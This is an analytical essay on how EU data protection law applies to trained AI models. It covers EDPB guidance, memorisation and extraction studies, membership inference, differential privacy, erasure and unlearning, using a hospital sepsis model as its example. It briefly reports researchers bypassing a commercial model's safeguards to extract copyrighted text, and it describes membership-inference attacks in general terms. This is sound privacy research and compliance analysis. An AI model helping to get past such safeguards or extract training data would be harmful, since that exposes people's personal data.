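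The controller has to supply the evidence. It can show that it chose its sources carefully, removed unnecessary personal data before training, used methods that limit memorisation and attacked its own model to test whether personal data could be extracted. Passing such tests proves resistance only to the attacks the controller tried. Output filters can stop a chatbot from repeating a phone number in response to a query, but they don't prevent extraction, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. If the controller's documents don't convince the authority, it can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has yet extracted personal data from the model.

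The opinion guides the authorities but doesn't bind the courts, which have so far dealt with a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store or reproduce the training pictures. Hacker sees a structural parallel between the copyright and personal data questions. If the parallel holds, the two judgments support the EDPB's case-by-case approach better than Hamburg's general rule.

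### The same data in different hands

The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failing Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the comments, replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The coded comments were personal data for the SRB but not necessarily for Deloitte. Even so, the Court held that the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their comments depended on whether the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them. By the same logic, the hospital has to tell its patients about the company even if the company can't identify any of them.

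The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that they are a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026, and are meant to replace guidance from 2014. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent institute that decides for itself how to use them. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute can find out. If it worked on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's knowledge would count instead.

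The sepsis company makes decisions jointly with the hospital, so its own ability to identify patients matters, but it works every day with people who hold the key linking the codes to patients. The EDPB takes into account any means of identification that a data holder can access through someone else, and it accepts a contractual ban on re-identification only as a supplement to technical measures. The company should therefore treat the coded records as personal data.

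The ruling helps much less with published weights, because anyone can hold them. The EDPB's list of people who might try to identify someone includes friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, unethical companies and criminals. Data are also personal for the sender if the sender is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can identify the people concerned.

The GDPR Omnibus proposal would change that last rule. Under the Commission's definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify anyone from it, even if a later recipient could. A company could then treat a model as anonymous while selling it to a buyer able to extract names from it, and only the buyer would have duties under the GDPR. The member states have rejected this change.

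### Learning about patients or about one patient

The draft sets out three criteria for anonymity. A dataset passes "No Record Isolation" if it contains no unique combination of values that relates to one individual. It passes "No Linkage" if nobody can match its records with other data on the same people. It passes "No Inference" if nobody can use it to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail any of them, the controller has to examine whether the failure allows someone to identify a person.

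A model's weights don't usually contain separate records, so the main concern is that someone could infer personal data from them. Totals can also reveal facts about individuals. In an example from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 between them, and an internal report gives a total of €480,000 for five of the six. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

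However, a useful model has to allow some conclusions about people. If the sepsis model rates a new patient as high risk, it has applied what it learned from thousands of others. The EDPB distinguishes this kind of inference from a leak by comparing two versions of the result, one produced with a person's record and one without it. If both versions support the same conclusion about that person, the conclusion comes from knowledge about the population. If only the version produced with the record supports it, the conclusion relies on the person's own data, and the result may be personal data.

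### Evidence on memorisation

Language models can reproduce long passages from their training data. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was at least one half for about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the share was 0.13%.

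*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems using only queries. After the researchers bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost 96% of a Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

These results are hard to reconcile with Hamburg's claim that language models store nothing recoverable. Novels aren't personal data, but models memorise names and addresses in the same way. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text, some containing people's contact details. A language model published without strong evidence that personal data can't be recovered from it probably can't count as anonymous. The difference between the two novels suggests that people whose details appear on many pages are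 most at risk, and that removing duplicates from the training data is one of the most useful precautions.

A model's size also limits how much it can memorise. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured capacity using random data, which a model can learn only by memorising. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

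That figure comes from language models, but it allows a rough estimate for the sepsis network, which learns from 100,000 patients:

| Parameters | Total capacity | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 180,000 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 10 million | 36 million bits | 360 bits |

The smaller network can't hold everyone's records, but it could still hold a few in detail, most likely those of unusual patients. If one record took 5,000 bits, there would be room for 36. The average is therefore not enough for a legal test that protects every individual, but it is a good reason to choose the smallest network that works. The EDPB likewise wants the controller's documentation to include the ratio of training data to parameters.

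### Evidence on membership inference

The sepsis model only produces a risk score, so it can't output a patient's file. A more realistic attack is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on cases they were trained on. An attacker can train comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and check which group the published model resembles.

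Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest membership inference attacks on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained their comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked better than chance, but in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranks them correctly 70% of the time.

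Such a score is an average, so it can look insignificant to a developer even when the attack identifies a few people with near certainty. The EDPB considers an attack successful even if it works against only one person, but it doesn't count a correct guess that the attacker can't tell apart from the wrong ones.

The important figure is therefore how often the attack is right when it claims to have found someone. Suppose a region has a million inhabitants, of whom 100,000 are in the hospital's training data, and an attack flags 1% of them:

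| Share of other inhabitants wrongly flagged | Patients flagged | Others flagged | Flagged people who really were patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |

In the first case, the attacker can't rely on the answer. In the second, 1,000 people have lost some of their privacy, although the attack misses 99% of the patients. The hospital should ask its testers for results at very low error rates as well as an overall score.

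The attack's usefulness also depends on what the attacker needs to know beforehand and what the attack reveals. To test whether someone's data was used to train the sepsis model, an attacker needs that person's readings, and whoever has the readings usually already knows about the hospital stay. The attack is much more useful against, for example, a model that takes only age, weight and a routine blood test as inputs and was trained on patients of an HIV clinic, because membership in the training data reveals the diagnosis.

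### Differential privacy

Attack tests can't rule out a better attack next year. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead, and it builds on the same comparison as the EDPB's test for inference, between results with and without one person's data. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible models:

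Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability. The formula limits how much one person's data can change the probability of producing any particular model. ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. δ (delta) is a very small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit. It should be far below one divided by the number of people, so well under 1 in 100,000 for the hospital.

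Suppose an attacker considers it equally likely that a patient is in the data or not. If δ is small enough to ignore, the attacker can become at most this certain after studying the model:

| ε | e^ε | Greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually fall short of them. Still, a developer who advertises differential privacy with an ε of 8 guarantees very little protection. The EDPB recommends the technique but has not set a value for ε.

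To achieve the guarantee, the training software limits how much each record can change the weights in any one step, then adds random noise. This makes the model less accurate. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in September 2025, has an ε of at most 2. Google found no memorised text in it, but said its general performance was similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered about 11% of the questions correctly, against about 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3, which Google trained without the guarantee.

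VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone whose details appear in 50 sequences gets far weaker protection. Since the legal test concerns people, the hospital should treat all the data from one patient, including data from repeated stays, as a single record.

Accuracy falls most for unusual patients and small groups. The limit on each record's influence most affects the records that the model has most to learn from, and the noise hides patterns that only a few people share. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2019) showed that a private model for classifying faces lost much more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. Strong privacy could therefore make it harder to meet the AI Act's requirements on bias and accuracy, so the sepsis team would have to repeat its bias test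 on the private version.

### When training was unlawful

Suppose the hospital is in a country like Ireland and trained the model without the patients' consent or a waiver. The EDPB describes three scenarios.

In the first case, the weights contain personal data and the hospital itself uses the model. Whether the original breach makes this use unlawful depends partly on whether training and use have separate purposes. If the hospital relies on legitimate interest, the breach counts against it in the balancing test.

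In the second scenario, the weights contain personal data and another organisation uses the model, for example a clinic that downloads it. The clinic must check how the developer obtained the data and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check must be. If the model is part of a high-risk system, the provider's declaration under the AI Act will state that the system complies with data protection law. The clinic can take this into account but can't treat it as proof.

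In the third case, the developer trains unlawfully but makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to the model, and the earlier breach doesn't affect its later use. The alarm still processes new patients' readings, and each hospital needs a legal ground for that.

An authority can respond to unlawful training with a fine, a temporary limit on processing, or an order to delete part or all of the dataset. It can also order the deletion of the model if that is proportionate. It has to consider the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and whether retraining would solve the problem. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

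The third scenario seems to reward developers for laundering data, since a company could take records it had no right to, train an anonymous model and keep the profits. The EDPB answers that authorities can still act against the training itself. A large fine could remove the profit, but an order to delete a model that contains no personal data would be harder to justify as proportionate. It would make little sense to ban a safe and useful sepsis alarm in every other hospital because the first hospital broke the law, if its patients no longer face any risk from the model.

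### Telling people about the research

People can exercise their rights only if they know about the research. Under Article 13(3) of the GDPR, an organisation that collected data from people for one purpose must inform them before it uses the data for another. The hospital must therefore tell its former patients about the study early enough for them to think about it and object.

The GDPR's exception for disproportionate effort is in Article 14, which covers data obtained from somebody else. The company can rely on it if it receives the records from the hospital, but the wording doesn't cover the hospital. The EDPB's draft on scientific research would still let an organisation inform people indirectly if it no longer has their contact details and can't find them with reasonable effort. It could use websites, local newspapers, patients' associations or notices in clinics and pharmacies. But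 an organisation that expects to do research later may not knowingly delete contact details and then claim that it can't reach anyone. The GDPR Omnibus proposal would add an express exception for research to Article 13.

Where Article 14 applies, informing people individually is more likely to take disproportionate effort if the dataset covers very many people, the addresses are out of date or the data are more than ten years old. The controller has to weigh that effort against how people would be affected by not being told about the research individually. The exception for disproportionate effort isn't available if the controller can easily and lawfully obtain many current addresses. In Denmark, most adults have an official digital mailbox, so a hospital would struggle to argue that writing to 100,000 patients is too much work, even though it may not need their consent for the research.

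Those who scrape the web can rely on the same exception only if they can show that they meet its conditions. Linguists who study old forum posts may have only the posters' usernames, so a public notice on each forum may be the best they can do.

A different exception applies if individual notice would seriously impair the research. In the EDPB's example, social scientists study reports of suspected child abuse. If the suspects were told, they would all object and the study would fail. This kind of research needs strong safeguards, such as ethical approval, and the researchers should still publish general information about it. The sepsis team can't use this exception, because telling past patients about the study wouldn't change their old readings.

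It would be sensible for the hospital and the company to send one joint notice, since the hospital has the addresses and the company can describe its part in the project. The notice should explain how to object, say that the records are coded and not anonymous, and warn that once a result is anonymous, nobody can retrieve a person's data from it.

### Objection and erasure

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, to processing based on a public-interest task or legitimate interest. A researcher may refuse the objection if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB extends this to private researchers whose legitimate interest coincides with a public one, but interprets "necessary" strictly. It is harder to argue that the research needs any one person's data when the dataset covers more people.

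Even if the data are necessary, the controller has to consider the person's situation. Someone with a rare disease may be recognisable in coded records, and a researcher's relative has good reason to worry about being recognised by family.

Article 17 requires a ground for erasure, such as that the controller no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent or successfully objected, or that the processing was unlawful. Researchers can refuse only if erasure would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. In an example from the EDPB, a developer who has changed their first name asks an institute studying the history of a piece of open-source software to delete an entry with their old name. The institute may refuse because the study has to show accurately who worked on the software at each point.

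That example is debatable, because the institute could perhaps replace the name with a code and still follow each developer's work. But it does show that a refusal needs a more specific reason than "We need as much data as possible".

Under this rule, member states can further restrict some rights for research, but not the right to erasure. The EDPB mentions such laws in Denmark, Finland and Italy. Other national laws give people more rights than the GDPR does, so a team has to check national law before it answers a request.

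### One patient's request

A teacher who survived sepsis in 2022 reads the hospital's notice and asks the hospital to erase her data from the study. Her cousin works on the research team and could recognise her from an unusual complication, even without her name.

The hospital relies on its public-interest task, so the patient has no consent to withdraw. It should treat her request as an objection combined with a request for erasure. The request concerns the research copy of her data, so the hospital may keep her ordinary medical file, which it needs for her care and usually has to keep by law.

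#### Before training

The hospital uses its key to find her code, deletes her record from the training data and tells the company to do the same. She is one of 100,000 patients and one of 2,000 with sepsis, so the study loses 0.05% of its sepsis cases. The hospital can't credibly claim that this impairs the research. It might be able to if the study concerned a rare infection with only eight known patients.

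#### After training

If she writes after the model has been trained, the hospital has to consider the dataset and the weights separately. It may have good reason to keep the dataset while reviewers are still checking the results, but it could move her record to a file her cousin can't open. It should delete the record once the checks are over.

The right to erasure covers the weights only if they aren't anonymous. In that case, the hospital has to remove her data from them too, unless the research exception applies. It can try to remove the data in three ways.

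The only way to remove her data completely is to delete her record and retrain the model from the beginning. For a large language model, removing one person's data this way could cost millions of euros. The sepsis network is small, and retraining it might take a few hours on one computer. Testing the new version before anyone relied on it would take much longer. The team could collect requests and retrain every few months. The GDPR allows one month to answer a request, with up to two more if the request is complex or there are many of them.

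The team could also prepare for such requests before training. It could divide the patients into 20 groups, train a small network on each and average the results. An erasure would then require retraining only one network, a twentieth of the work. But each network would learn from only about 100 sepsis cases and might be much less accurate.

The third way is approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished weights to weaken the influence of certain data. It is fast but unreliable. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that were supposed to have forgotten certain texts. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained about 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. Storing the weights with less precision, a common way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%, because most of the knowledge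 had been hidden rather than removed.

Hacker rightly considers it nearly infeasible to remove an individual's data directly from a model's parameters, but this isn't necessary for a small model that its developers can retrain without the data. The hospital can therefore comply with the teacher's request as long as it controls the weights. The developer of a large language model will more often have to rely on output filters. The EDPB recognises these as a safeguard, but they leave the data in the weights.

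#### After publication

Retraining doesn't change copies of the weights that strangers have already downloaded. The hospital can replace the file on its website and take reasonable steps to tell others about the request, but it can't make them delete their copies. The partners therefore have to determine whether the weights are anonymous before they publish them.

### Publishing the sepsis weights

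The partners may publish the weights only if they can show that the weights are anonymous no matter who holds them. Otherwise they would be disclosing health data to the public, and neither the hospital's research task nor the company's legitimate interest is likely to justify that.

They have a good chance of showing it, because the network is small, works on numbers and outputs only a risk score. They should leave doctors' notes out of the published version, since free text contains names and unusual stories. They should train the network with patient-level differential privacy, then attack the finished weights with the strongest known methods, paying particular attention to patients with rare combinations of readings. The documentation should state the value of ε, the error rates of the attacks and who carried them out.

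If the noise makes the alarm miss too many cases, or too many in one group, the partners can try to establish anonymity through attack tests alone, though this is a weaker argument for a file that anybody can download. If that argument fails, they should publish the paper and the code and keep the weights on the hospital's servers, where approved researchers can test them under an agreement. The weights would still be personal data, but far fewer people could attack them and the hospital could carry out erasure requests.

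The code also needs checking, because researchers sometimes leave a few real records in a test file or in a program's saved output. Those records would be personal data however well the team had protected the weights.

The EDPB recommends a safety margin when anonymity depends on what others can do, because attacks improve and more data become available for comparison. It also advises organisations to reassess anonymised data from time to time. The partners can do that with the file on their website, but not with copies other people have made, so the file must have that margin when they publish it.
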